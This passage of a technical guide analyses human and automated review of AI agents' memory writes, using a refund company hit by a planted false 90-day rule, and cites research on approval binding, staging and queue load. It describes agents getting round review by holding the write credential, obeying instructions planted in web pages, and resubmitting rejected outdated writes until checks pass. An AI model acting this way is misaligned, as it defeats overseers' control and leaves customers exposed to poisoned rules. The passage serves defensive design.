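An approval given without checking the entry can be worse than no approval. Once the head of refunds has approved the 90-day rule, the agent and other staff will treat it as company policy, and software will compare later entries with it. The company can limit the damage by raising an entry's trust level only when the reviewer has named independent evidence for it. Otherwise the entry should stay in staging, even if someone has clicked "approve".

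The company can also test its reviews by occasionally putting false entries into the queue and recording how many the reviewers stop. The software has to label these entries in a way reviewers can't see and make sure that agents can never retrieve them. Each entry should be a plausible note with a wrong detail, because crude commands would make the reviewers look much better than they are.

A reliable estimate takes a fair number of tests. If reviewers really catch 20% of such entries, the measured rate in 100 tests will usually fall between about 12% and 28%. With only 20 tests, it could easily fall anywhere between 5% and 40%. The company may have to combine several reviewers' results, and it should include genuine entries in the same count so that it doesn't reward people for rejecting everything.

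If reviewers still catch only about 20% of bad entries when the screen shows sources and conflicting entries, adding a second reviewer who sees the same screen won't help much. The company would do better to stop the agent from saving refund rules and have it read the refund period from the written policy each time.

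## Tying an approval to the exact write it covers

A careful review protects the refund company only if its software saves exactly what the reviewer approved. In many systems, a log records the reviewer's click as an approval, and another program saves the entry afterwards. If the text changes in between, the log will show an approval for text nobody reviewed.

Suppose the company does extend its refund period to 45 days for orders placed in December. The support agent reads the announcement and proposes a rule for its own memory. The rule belongs in tier 3, so one reviewer has to approve it. The change should go through five steps.

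1. The agent proposes the rule. It can send text and sources to the review software, but it can't write to the store.
2. The software puts the proposal in staging, where no agent can retrieve it.
3. The head of refunds sees a diff. The refund period changes from 30 to 45 days for December orders, and the $200 limit stays the same.
4. She approves the change. The software records her name, the time, the version of the current rule that the diff used, and a hash of the proposed entry. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing a single character gives a different code.
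5. A separate program, the committer, checks this record and saves the entry. No other program has the password for writing to the store.

The committer saves the entry only if all three of these hold:

hash(entry to be saved) = hash in the approval,
current version of the rule = version in the diff,
earlier uses of the approval = 0.

The hash should cover the sentence, the store it is going to, who can read it, and whether the write adds, replaces or deletes an entry. Otherwise an approval for one agent's memory could be used to put the same sentence in a store that every agent reads.

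### What goes wrong without each step

Without staging, an agent can act on an entry before anyone has approved or rejected it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a memory system that hides staged entries from other agents until they pass automatic checks. In its example, a support agent looks up an order and stages the belief that it qualifies for a refund. When the researchers let agents read staged entries, task success fell to 68.9%, and agents read such an entry in about one of every nine test cases. In a harder set of tests, removing the rules on who can see what made the system fail every case designed to test such reads.

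MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while a staged entry is pending. This works when automatic checks take moments. If a person takes a day to decide, one pending entry could stop every refund for that day. A company with human reviewers should therefore hide pending entries but let the agent keep working from the approved ones.

The text can also change after approval. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited the software that runs agents in *Approve What, Exactly?* and found that in four of the eight products where they could measure it, something could alter the approved action before it ran. Even without an attacker, a memory product that rewrites each entry as it saves it, as Mem0 does, will store a sentence the reviewer never saw, so the rewriting has to happen before the review.

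Even if the entry stays the same, saving it can change something else. For example, the database might automatically update a summary of all refund rules when it receives the December rule. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a program built to catch such side effects. It makes the write inside a database transaction that it can still cancel, lists every resulting change, and accepts the write only if the list exactly matches what the application approved. If it can't confirm that the list is complete, it doesn't treat the write as a success.

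In tests on 12 business tasks, covering 39 combinations of task and fault, EffectMatch rejected the mismatch in all three runs of each combination. It also let all the correct runs through. It can prevent unapproved changes only where it can hold them back for inspection. For example, if saving an entry sends an email to staff, EffectMatch can't cancel the email.

An approval can also go out of date. If the head of refunds approves 45 days on Monday and the company shortens the offer to 40 days on Tuesday, the committer shouldn't save the old figure on Wednesday. The version check prevents this, but the agent may get around it by resubmitting the write. In some of the MemTX tests, the agent resubmitted an outdated write that the system had correctly rejected. The new attempt started from a fresh copy of the store that already contained the newer entry, so the write no longer looked outdated.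 With three of the five models tested, neither MemTX nor any of the eight methods it was compared with stopped these writes. A resubmitted proposal should therefore go back to a reviewer with its earlier rejection attached.

If an approval named only a person and a time, someone could attach the approval for the December rule to the false 90-day rule. The hash prevents this, and the one-use limit stops anyone from reusing the approval to restore the December rule after the company has withdrawn it. EffectMatch marks an approval as used before the write begins, and it stays used even if the program crashes, so a restart can't repeat the write.

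These checks are useless if there is another way to write to the store. Dash and colleagues found that agents save summaries and skills on their own, which is one such route. Import scripts and scheduled clean-up jobs are others. Giving the write password only to the committer closes most of these routes, because a program without the password can't save anything. An agent that has the password can skip the review, either on its own or by following instructions planted in a page it reads.

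### memorywire's approval channel

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, June 2026) proposes a common format for memory requests, with an approval step that works across different stores. It defines five operations: remember, recall, forget, merge and expire.

A request to remember something has an approval flag, which is off by default. If the flag is on, the software writes the entry to the store immediately but puts −1 in the field that normally holds the time of deletion. Searches return only entries where that field is empty, so agents can't recall the pending entry. If a reviewer approves it, the software empties the field and the entry becomes active.

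The review request contains the operation, the agent's identifier, the original request and a diff against the current state, with an optional explanation. The response contains the decision, the reviewer's identity and the time, with an optional reason.

Neither message includes a hash of the entry. In the SQLite version, the software finds the row by its identifier, the agent's identifier and the pending marker, then activates whatever text the row contains at that moment. If someone with access to the database changes 45 days to 90 while the entry is waiting, the reviewer's approval will activate the 90-day version.

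Whoever sends a request can set the flag, so a misled agent could leave it off. A company will therefore need to add policy rules that send certain requests to review whether or not the flag is set. memorywire also has a background task that runs every 60 seconds by default and turns recent items into long-term facts. It writes through the same interface as the agent, so the company's rules have to cover it too.

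Reviewers can approve or reject requests to remember, forget and merge, but the default approval process doesn't cover requests to expire. An expire request deletes, archives or demotes every entry that meets a condition, such as being older than a year. The refund company's note about the $200 limit may well be older than that, so an expire request could delete it without review.

The weakest part is access to the review screen, which depends on one shared token. Everyone who has the token can make the same decisions, so the software can't let only the head of refunds approve changes to refund rules, and a name in the log doesn't prove who decided. An agent that found the token could approve its own entries. The token is optional, and without it the screen has no login. Another optional feature approves requests automatically after a reviewer has made the same decision several times. Munirathinam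 plans to add separate permissions for each reviewer and study how people use the screen.

### Guarded Commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) goes much further in tying an approval to what it covers. Its design is for irreversible actions in general, such as merging an agent's code into a company's main software or publishing a translation. Its equivalent of the committer is called a commit adapter.

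The design stores every decision in an append-only ledger, where software can add entries but can't change or delete them. Each entry includes the reviewer's identity, the time, the version of the approval policy and a snapshot of the evidence the reviewer saw. It also records which version of the review screen displayed the evidence, so an auditor can reconstruct the screen.

When a new action begins, a trusted program called the transaction manager records the policy version and the current end of the ledger. Later checks use these fixed values. The reviewer can approve, edit or reject the proposal. Before the action runs, the adapter checks four conditions.

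1. An approval covers the path. There may be several routes to an action, and each has its own required type of approval. The adapter checks the route that the software actually took. The language model never supplies this information. At the refund company, an approval on the route for merging notes wouldn't count on the route for new rules.
2. The versions match. The decision must use the same policy version and the same state of the ledger that the transaction manager noted at the start.
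3. The hash matches. The adapter must act on exactly the version the reviewer approved. If she edits it, the record holds three hashes, for the original, her edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
4. Any reuse or automation is valid. If the decision comes from an earlier review or an automatic rule, it must meet further requirements.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action and the workflow goes back for validation or a new review. If the action fails for a technical reason after approval, the adapter retries it with a key computed from the approval record. The receiving system can use the key to recognise a repeated request, but the design can't force it to.

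The guarantee depends on only the adapter holding the credential for the action, such as a password or token. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where they can reach the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. They suggest three remedies, which a company can combine. The transaction manager can issue a short-lived token that works only for one action on one version of the text. Network rules can prevent the agent from contacting the store directly. The company can run the agent's tools in a sandbox that has no access to the credential.

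With the credential confined, an attacker who controls the agent can prevent an action but can't forge an approval. The design offers no protection if the attacker controls the adapter, the ledger service, the transaction manager or the program that validates routes.

### Reusing an earlier decision

Reviewers may see the same proposal many times. Guarded Commits can reuse an earlier decision, but only if it meets three conditions. The policy version must be the same. The context must match exactly after the software has removed differences that don't matter, such as line endings. The earlier reviewer must still have sufficient authority, which the software checks again or confirms from an unexpired credential.

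Each reuse creates a new ledger record that points to the original decision. The record contains the current text's hash and the results of the checks, and the adapter treats it like a new approval. The software can reuse only original decisions, not records created by an earlier reuse.

The difficult part is deciding what belongs in the context. If the refund company compares only the subject and source of two proposals, an approval for "45 days for December orders" could also cover "90 days for December orders" from the same email address. The context should include the full entry, the store it is going to, the text of its sources and any existing entries that conflict with it.

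Reusing rejections is less risky. If the agent keeps finding the planted page and proposing the same 90-day rule, the software can reject it each time without bothering the head of refunds. If the company later changes its written policy, the context no longer matches and the proposal goes back to her.

The design also allows a fixed rule to approve writes automatically. The policy has to define which cases the rule covers, what the software checks, what those checks miss and how to reverse a mistake. A good record of agreement with reviewers isn't enough to justify such a rule.

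### A replay of 271,035 decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on public records of past work. They converted 271,035 cases into ledger records and calculated how many reviews the software could have avoided, first by reusing decisions and then by adding automatic rules. They also counted how often the result differed from what a person had decided. The table gives both as shares of all cases.

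| Type of work | Cases | Avoided / different, reuse only | Avoided / different, reuse and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% / 0.04% | 8.5% / 0.1% |
| Translations of Wikipedia articles | 236,532 | 16.8% / 5.3% | 25.0% / 10.6% |
| Suggestions in a writing assistant | 1,447 | 72.0% / 27.6% | 72.0% / 27.6% |

For code changes, reuse and a rule covering documentation-only changes together avoided about one review in 12. Only about 1% of the avoided reviews had a different recorded outcome, compared with about 42% for translations and about 38% for writing suggestions.

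The choice of context may partly explain this. For translations, the context contained the original passage and the language pair but not the machine's draft, so a decision about one draft could carry over to another. For writing suggestions, it contained the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion. That would be like approving a refund rule without looking at the number of days.

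One automatic rule caused about half of the differences in translation. It skipped review for short, low-risk passages that passed terminology and structure checks. People had made a different decision in roughly 63% of the cases it skipped. Some had smoothed awkward phrases or changed the word order, which the checks didn't cover. The ledger made it possible to trace these differences to the rule, which is a good reason to record the source of every decision.

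The replay can't show whether the design would stop an attack. The software reproduced the recorded hash for all 252,386 cases that had a stored text, which confirms that the records are intact, but nobody was trying to get around the adapter. The program that checks routes made no mistakes on 999 invented plans, some with deliberate faults, but the researchers wrote those plans themselves. The public records contain no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the savings from reuse measure how often similar cases recur. A company that checks authority would probably avoid fewer reviews.

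A difference from a past decision doesn't prove an error either, since the person may have been wrong or may have edited a good translation. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the four conditions can't show whether a decision is correct. For example, the false 90-day rule will pass all four if the head of refunds approves it.

### Applying the design to a knowledge base

The company should apply the four conditions to every write in tiers 3 and 4, since refunds already paid because of a saved entry are hard to recover even if someone deletes the entry. Writes in the automatic tiers should go through the same committer, with a ledger record of the rule that allowed each one. Otherwise, those tiers would be a second path to the store.

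Guarded Commits fixes the versions of the policy and the ledger, but not the version of the article that the reviewer compared with the proposal. If two people approve different changes to the refund article, both based on Monday's text, each change could pass all four conditions, and the second would overwrite the first. The committer should also check the article's version, as it does for the December rule.

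The design also applies the policy that was in force when the action began. This makes sense for a code change that someone reviews within the hour, but a refund rule may wait for days. If the company tightens its tiers in the meantime, it should restart the proposals still waiting.

The agent can act on a saved rule for years, whereas a code merge happens once, so an approval for the December rule should include an end date. The store should also keep the approved hash with the entry so software can check the hash at each retrieval, as it does with Sharma's tags.

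Tier 4 needs another extension because Guarded Commits assumes one decision for each required approval and leaves approval by several people for future work. The committer would have to find two records from different people, both with the same hash. If the second reviewer edits the entry, the first has to approve the new version.

Withdrawals of a permission, such as the temporary $300 limit, still have to take effect immediately. The adapter normally blocks a write that has no approval, so the policy needs a rule that automatically allows withdrawals.

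### Two working arrangements

Cloudflare's tutorial *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* contains complete code for an agent that searches a knowledge base and adds documents to it. Searches run immediately, but each save pauses before the upload so that a person can see the document's name and full text, then approve or reject it. An approved document becomes searchable within seconds. Someone can later undo the save, which deletes the document.

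The language model writes small programs that call the search and save functions. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, these programs never receive the credentials for the knowledge base, and Cloudflare's software intercepts each call before it runs. The agent therefore can't skip the approval by writing different code.

But the approval step protects only one function, so other code can still write to the knowledge base without approval. The tutorial's own setup code uploads a first document this way, which is harmless there. The sample also has no login for reviewers, and its test script simply approves the first save on the list. A company that copies the code would have to add a login and a diff.

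When the program resumes after approval, it also reuses the results of completed steps, which may be out of date. In the tutorial's example, the agent searches for onboarding instructions and saves a new page only if it finds none. If a colleague adds such a page while the approval is pending, the program will still use the old search result and save its own version. The refund company's version check would help only if it also covered entries that didn't exist when the agent searched.

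*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, November 2026) describes a slower process. The system of that name helps people use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. When it finds a gap in the documentation, it drafts an addition and prepares a pull request, a proposed set of edits that others can inspect before they take effect. The system's account doesn't have permission to merge the edits, and a designated owner of the affected files has to approve them first. The system updates the index that its assistant searches only after that approval.

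| | Cloudflare's tutorial | AskALCF |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a proposal | A user's request in a chat | A gap found in past answers or support tickets |
| Who can approve it | Anyone who can call the approval function | The designated owner of the files |
| What happens after approval | The software uploads the document | The edits merge and the search index updates |
| What happens if nobody answers | The save remains pending | The edits can't merge |

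In AskALCF, documentation edits never reach the index without the owner's approval, so silence doesn't count as agreement. Jiang and colleagues state this rule for a different part of the system, where experts check the software's explanations of bad answers and any item they leave unanswered stays "uncertain".

No edit from the software has yet gone through the whole AskALCF process, so there is no evidence of how long owners take or how many bad edits they catch. In an offline test, the researchers gave the assistant a new page that its owner had approved. The score for how many of the needed facts its answers used rose from 0.070 to 0.202. With an unrelated page of the same length, the score was 0.060. But across a wider set of questions, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved text were already in the documentation. For those facts, adding a page would have been the wrong repair and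 would have given the owners another text to keep up to date.

The refund company could use a process like Cloudflare's, with a login and the committer's checks, for the rules in its agent's memory. AskALCF's process fits changes to knowledge-base articles about refunds better, because staff and other agents rely on those articles and the company already knows who is responsible for them.

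## How much review a scheme needs and what still gets through

The committer can hold a write in staging indefinitely, but a person eventually has to read it. Suppose the refund company grows and its agents propose 2,000 writes a day. Software sorts 70% of them into the two automatic tiers, 25% into tier 3 and 5% into tier 4. People also check a random 5% of the automatic writes afterwards.

### A day's workload

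| Tier | Writes a day | Review | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (automatic) | 1,400 | 70 sampled writes, 2 minutes each | 2.3 |
| 3 (one reviewer) | 500 | 2 minutes each | 16.7 |
| 4 (two reviewers) | 100 | 10 minutes from each reviewer | 33.3 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 52.3 |

Almost two thirds of the review time goes to 5% of the writes. If a person can review carefully for six hours a day, the company needs nine reviewers.

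Tier 4 also requires review by the content's owner. If the head of refunds owned all 100 of those entries, she would need 16.7 hours a day to review them, so the company has to divide ownership among at least three people.

Shortening the tier 4 reviews saves the most time. If better evidence on the screen cuts each one from ten minutes to eight, the company saves 6.7 hours a day, compared with 2.3 hours from ending the sampling altogether.

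### What passes each tier

An estimate of what gets through needs several assumptions, all of them invented for this example:

- 1% of the writes in every tier are poisoned, and software sorts them all correctly.
- Automatic screening catches none of them, because they are plainly worded falsehoods.
- A weak reviewer catches 20% of the poisoned entries and a strong one 80%, and the two reviewers in tier 4 make independent mistakes.
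- When a sampled entry turns out to be bad, someone removes it before an agent uses it.
- An accepted bad entry does $10 of harm in the automatic tiers, $1,000 in tier 3 and $10,000 in tier 4.

The weak rate is close to what untrained panels achieved in the audit by Zou and colleagues. The strong rate is an optimistic guess at what experts who check the sources would achieve.

| Tier | Poisoned entries a day | Left with weak / strong review | Harm without review | Harm with weak / strong review |
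|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 13.9 / 13.4 | $140 | $139 / $134 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.0 / 1.0 | $5,000 | $4,000 / $1,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.64 / 0.04 | $10,000 | $6,400 / $400 |
| Total | 20 | 18.5 / 14.5 | $15,140 | $10,539 / $1,534 |

Even strong reviewers leave 14 or 15 of the 20 poisoned entries in place, but they prevent about 90% of the harm. Weak reviewers prevent about 30%.

At the earlier price of a dollar a minute, tier 3 costs $1,000 a day. Weak reviewers prevent $1,000 of harm on that tier, so the company would lose money once it counted the good entries they wrongly reject. Tier 4 costs $2,000 and is worth having even with weak reviewers, who prevent $3,600 of harm. Sampling costs $140 and prevents at most $6 of harm, so its value has to come from what the company learns.

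The result depends heavily on sorting entries correctly. If software puts one in ten of the dangerous entries that belong in tiers 3 and 4 into the automatic tiers, the harm with strong reviewers rises from about $1,500 to $2,800 a day. If the two strong reviewers in tier 4 always miss the same entries, the harm in that tier is $2,000 instead of $400.

Some experimental evidence supports focusing human review on selected cases. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a study by Kale and colleagues that compared human oversight of every case with oversight of flagged cases only. At a 1% false positive rate, overseeing only flagged cases improved the share of bad cases caught by about 15%. The study concerned agents that hide their misbehaviour, so the gain may not apply to memory entries.

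### How long a write waits

The simplest queue model has one reviewer who takes writes in order, with proposals arriving at random and review times varying widely around their average. In the long run,

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

where both rates are per hour and the time includes the review itself. A reviewer who needs two minutes per write has a capacity of 30 an hour. With 24 arrivals an hour, the mean time is 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes. With 29 arrivals it is a full hour. Arrivals have risen by about a fifth, but the wait is six times as long, because the reviewer has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

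Once arrivals exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies and the queue keeps growing. If the 500 tier 3 writes arrive evenly over eight hours, reviewers receive 62.5 an hour. Two reviewers can handle 60, so the backlog grows by about 20 writes a day. With three reviewers, each gets about 21 an hour and the mean time is six and a half minutes. A company that staffs only for the average workload should therefore expect long delays.

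The model also leaves out nights and weekends. A rule an agent proposes on Friday evening waits until Monday no matter how many reviewers the company has, and a tier 4 write waits for the slower of its two reviewers.

### Timeouts

AWS lists approval workflows without timeouts as a common mistake, because an agent can stall indefinitely when nobody is available. For most memory writes, the safe default when a review times out is to keep the current entry and leave the proposal out of the store. The refund company could pass an unanswered proposal to another qualified reviewer after four hours and let it expire after two days. It should record the proposal as "expired", not "rejected", because nobody judged it. Permission withdrawals are the exception and take effect immediately.

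Approving a write on timeout would let anyone who can delay the reviewers get an entry accepted. Software faults can also let entries through without review. Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions reserved for people, and an audit found that some scripts skipped the queue when a required component was missing. The company should therefore switch off parts of its review software in a test environment and confirm that the committer then refuses to save anything that needs approval.

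Someone also has to decide which work the agent should pause while a proposal is pending. Jarmak points out that one ambiguous case can block unrelated work if the agent pauses everything, but an agent that pauses nothing may have already acted by the time a reviewer rejects the proposal. While a new refund rule is pending, for example, the agent can keep serving customers under the old rule and set aside any request that only the new rule would allow.

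### Flooding the queue

A reviewer who can check 30 proposed writes an hour and receives 24 has room for six more. One customer could use up that room by sending the support desk slightly different claims about refunds, each of which the agent turns into a proposed rule. An agent can also use it up without an attacker, for example by resubmitting every rejected write or saving each sentence of a long document as a separate rule.

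A flood of proposed entries delays genuine corrections and tires reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, reviewers' catch rate fell sharply over long sessions. An attacker may need a tired reviewer to miss only one false entry. According to Jarmak, when agents produce more than people can check, reviewers skim, queues stall or managers loosen the review requirements.

AWS recommends monitoring the length of the queue, which would reveal a flood of proposals but not stop it. The company running the scheme can limit how many pending proposals may come from one customer, website or agent, and merge near-identical ones into a single decision. The limit has to apply to the source as well as the agent, because thousands of customers use the same agent. Proposals over the limit should stay out of the store. An attacker with many accounts can still get around the limit, so each tier needs its own queue,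 with the proposals that could do the most harm if wrong reviewed first.

False alarms also add to the queue. If the company has a person review every automatic write that a screen flags, a false positive rate of 1% adds about 14 reviews a day, or half an hour of work. A rate of 10% adds about 4.6 hours.

### Sampling and batching

Sampling replaces a full review with a random check. It gives each automatic write only a 5% chance of being seen, but it can show whether a class of writes is as harmless as the company assumed. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen writes and reject none, the true rejection rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

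1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 30 days of samples, *n* is 2,100 and the bound is 0.14%. The bound covers only entries that reviewers would reject, so it leaves out false entries they would miss. If they notice only a fifth of the bad entries, the share of bad entries could be as high as about 0.7%.

Jarmak recommends taking extra samples where the automatic checks are most likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the actual mix of writes. Suppose 100 of the 1,400 automatic writes come from unfamiliar websites. Reviewers check 30 of these and find three bad ones, and check 40 of the other 1,300 and find none. The raw error rate is 3 in 70, or 4.3%, but the estimate for all automatic writes is (100 × 10% + 1,300 × 0%) / 1,400, or 0.7%. The 10% rate for unfamiliar websites is more useful because it suggests that those writes need a reviewer.

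Batching saves reviewers the time of finding the same source repeatedly. If it takes 90 seconds to open a courier's service page and 30 seconds to compare a note with it, ten notes about that courier take 20 minutes to review separately and six and a half minutes together. Each note still needs its own decision. Batching makes the early notes wait for the later ones, so it suits facts that nobody needs urgently.

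Jarmak's own agents continue with mechanical work and save questions of judgement for a list that she goes through in the morning. Each question has to be answerable in one line and come with the options, a recommendation and the reason software can't decide. She hasn't measured how much attention this saves or how many errors get past it.

### Approving automatically after a run of approvals

The company can also move a whole class of writes to a lighter tier. The automatic approval option in Munirathinam's memorywire does this after a reviewer makes *N* consistent decisions, and the software logs each automatic decision. An investigator can use the log later, but by then agents may have been using an approved entry for weeks.

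By the formula above, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 26% after ten approvals without a rejection (*N* = 10). Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 approvals without a rejection.

A rule that waits for ten approvals in a row is weaker still, because a class of writes can try again after every rejection. If reviewers reject one write in four, a run of ten approvals takes about 67 decisions on average. With 500 tier 3 writes a day, a busy class could qualify on its first day. The company should choose the number of decisions in advance and look at all of them.

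Even 300 careful approvals don't protect against an adversary who supplies accurate notes until that class of write is approved automatically, then plants a false one. The statistical bound assumes that future writes will resemble past ones.

### Evidence for a lighter tier

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a stricter rule for giving agents more freedom. They track each skill separately. An agent starts by observing, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then submits work for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Observing to drafting takes only a person's authorisation. After that, promotion requires all of the following:

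- Over the latest set of outputs, people corrected a smaller share than they did three sets earlier.
- That share is below a fixed limit.
- If a validated quality score is available, enough of the outputs pass it.
- A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

The system automatically demotes an agent if its correction rate gets too high or its inputs become too unfamiliar. To get its freedom back, the agent has to meet the conditions again and receive a new authorisation.

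Letting the system tighten control automatically but requiring a person to loosen it makes sense for memory, because an unnecessary review usually costs a few dollars and a false rule can cost thousands. But some details need to change. Read literally, the requirement for improvement would keep an agent from ever being promoted if it had needed no corrections from the start, since its correction rate can't fall. Once an agent acts alone, people intervene only in exceptional cases, so the rate could stay low simply because nobody is checking. For automatic demotion to work, the company would have to keep reviewing samples from the class.

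Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may also mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend periodic seeded checks. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a language model judged the quality of the written answers. The pilot did not test whether the promotion rule keeps out bad agents.

Jarmak also wants promotion to cover one kind of action at a time and suggests recording what reviewers change as well as what they approve. For example, if the agent proposes 100 lessons about packaging, reviewers might approve 60 unchanged, approve 30 after editing, reject 6 and let 4 expire.

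| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved | 90% |
| Approved unchanged | 60% |
| Approved after editing | 30% |

The 90% approval rate may not justify automatic approval. If the edits mostly narrowed lessons that claimed too much, automatic approval would store 30 overbroad lessons. Counting only the entries that reached the store would raise the rate to 100%, because it would leave out the rejected and expired proposals.

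Jarmak adds a measure of the later outcome, since an entry that someone has to correct a month later wasn't a success. She mentions that a practitioner suggested a threshold of 95% unmodified approvals, but notes that no measurements support it. Nine unchanged approvals out of ten and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, but the smaller sample is much weaker evidence about the future. A new model or a changed prompt also requires fresh evidence, because the old record describes a different system.

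Some classes should never move down to lighter review, however good their record. Jarmak calls this a permanent approval floor and applies it to irreversible actions and those with wide effects. At the refund company, it would cover refund rules, permissions and changes to the sorting rules. Notes about courier opening hours could be approved automatically after several hundred approvals from varied sources, good results on seeded entries and a decision by the person responsible for deliveries.

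If an attacker triggers automatic tightening in several classes at once, reviewers may receive hundreds of extra writes a day. The software should keep the excess in staging until they have time to review it.

### Enforcing policy without people

When review takes 52 hours a day and the reviewers may be weak, a company might reasonably ask whether to use people at all. *Governed Memory* (Taheri, 2026) describes a system that applies policy to agents' memory automatically. Taheri works for Personize.ai, which uses the system commercially.

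Taheri describes a company where dozens of agents work on the same customers, often for many steps without human involvement. Each team has copied the company's rules into its own prompts. When the legal department changes a rule, no mechanism updates the 14 agent configurations that need the change. Governed Memory keeps the policies in one place and gives each agent the ones relevant to its task. This is better than relying on a reviewer to spot the same outdated rule in 14 memories.

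The system also checks what agents save. It removes secrets, compares structured values with the expected type, and skips facts that nearly duplicate stored ones. Three quality gates check for unresolved pronouns, statements that make no sense on their own, and relative dates such as "last week". In a test on 40 samples, the gates reduced the output's defect rate from 8.4% to 6.3%. The system followed its policies in all 50 scenarios designed to get around them.

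A false entry such as "Spring-sale orders qualify for a refund for 90 days" should pass all three gates, because it has no pronoun, makes sense on its own and contains no relative date. Reviewers are there to catch such entries, but Taheri reports no test in which someone tried to save one. With 50 successes out of 50, the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 5.8%. The data are synthetic, and Taheri says that the gates rely on simple patterns and that nobody has tested several agents writing about the same customer at once.

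When stored facts conflict, the system favours recent ones by halving a fact's weight every 38 days. In 25 of 30 test pairs, the answer included the newer fact. Favouring recent facts makes sense when a customer has changed cloud provider, but it would also help the false refund rule, because a correct note saved 76 days earlier would have only a quarter of the rule's weight. Keeping the refund period among the central policies would be safer, but the system selected only 88% of the relevant policies in Taheri's test.

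Other work also suggests that automatic control takes more than installing a memory product. In *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memories shared by several people, dedicated memory systems did not consistently beat simpler methods at controlling access and honouring deletions. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a system that applies all its controls on the main route for saving memories but only some of them on certain other routes. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a middle position as a design hypothesis, with stricter requirements for shared memories and a person or an explicit process to settle conflicts.

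The stronger argument for automation is that software applies a settled rule more consistently than people do. If the written policy gives 30 days, software can refuse any note that gives a different number, without a two-minute human review. Someone still has to decide whether the company should have a 90-day rule for the spring sale. The refund company can avoid a great deal of review if people approve each policy once and software enforces it, as long as no agent can turn its own note into a policy.

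### What an operator should watch

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of seeded false entries that reviewers catch, and of genuine entries they reject | Reviewers who have stopped checking, or who reject too much |
| Share of disguised high-risk entries that software sends to the right tier | Gaps in the sorting rules |
| Arrivals, capacity and the slowest tenth of waits, by tier | A queue close to overload |
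| Proposals by source, and the share that expire | Flooding, or an absent reviewer |
| Share approved unchanged, edited and rejected, by class | Classes that could move to another tier |
| Time per decision and number of decisions in the session | Hurried or tired reviewers |
| Bad entries in the automatic samples, weighted to the real mix | Classes that need a reviewer |
| Approved entries that someone later corrected | Errors that everyone missed |
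| Stored entries with no matching approval or automatic rule | A route around the committer |

Seeded entries take fairly little review time. Adding five a day to tier 3 and one a day to tier 4 takes 30 minutes of review time in total and gives about 100 results in tier 3 and 20 in tier 4 in a month. The operator should also test the sorting software with harmless-looking notes that would change a refund, such as a false delivery date, because sorting errors nearly doubled the harm in the example.

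Reviewers' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the review screen works. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 people in which making them think before accepting a computer's suggestion reduced overreliance, but participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings. The operator should watch for reviewers who paste the same reason every time or save entries without using the screen, and should fix the screen without removing the check.

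Before moving a class to a lighter tier, the operator should check both its approval rate and how many seeded errors reviewers caught. If reviewers approve 98% of lessons but miss most of the seeded errors, the company should first shorten their sessions or show them better evidence.

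## Finding and removing bad entries after approval

Some false entries will get past the reviewers. In the earlier example, 14 or 15 of the day's 20 poisoned entries stayed in the store even with strong reviewers. The refund company therefore needs a way to find such entries later and undo their effects.

Suppose two hurried reviewers approve the false 90-day rule for the support agent's memory on day 1. On day 5, the agent writes a summary of the spring sale that combines the rule with several true facts. It saves a procedure for late returns based on the rule on day 8, and a procedure for answering questions about the sale based on the summary on day 12. Reviewers approve both procedures because each is consistent with an approved rule. By day 20, when somebody finds the mistake, the agent has paid 25 wrong refunds averaging $60.

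How much of this the company can undo depends on what its software recorded.

| Record | What the company can do with it on day 20 |
|---|---|
| Source of the entry | Find other entries from the same web page or customer |
| Approvers and their stated reasons | See what they checked, and recheck their other approvals from the same session |
| Versions | See which text was active on each day and restore an earlier one |
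| Entries derived from it | Find the summary and both procedures |
| Decisions that relied on it | Find the 25 refunds and the customers who got wrong advice |

The committer can record the source, approvers and version when it saves the rule. Entries and decisions based on the rule come later, so the software also has to log which entries the agent was using each time the agent writes or acts.

### Detecting the mistake

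Someone might discover the rule when an accountant sees a refund on day 74 after delivery, a sampled entry conflicts with the written policy, or a customer complains about getting only 30 days for a winter order. All of these involve a record or a person outside the agent's memory.

A second agent is a much less reliable check if it reads the same memory. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) had several agents share a store that held an outdated policy and its replacement. When the agent doing the task followed the outdated policy, a reviewing agent that looked up what to do for itself chose the same wrong action in 96.3% of runs.

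One false entry is also a reason to look for others. Munirathinam built a benchmark for this, PurgeBench, and describes it in the paper on memorywire. It puts 30 poisoned entries into a store, runs a clean-up procedure and computes a score,

score = [2·E·U / (E + U)] × R,

where E is the share of poison removed, U is the share of useful content kept, and R measures how well the store resists the poison coming back. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of E and U, which is low if either is low. A procedure that removes 80% of the poison, keeps 90% of the useful content and scores 0.9 for resistance gets 0.76. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero.

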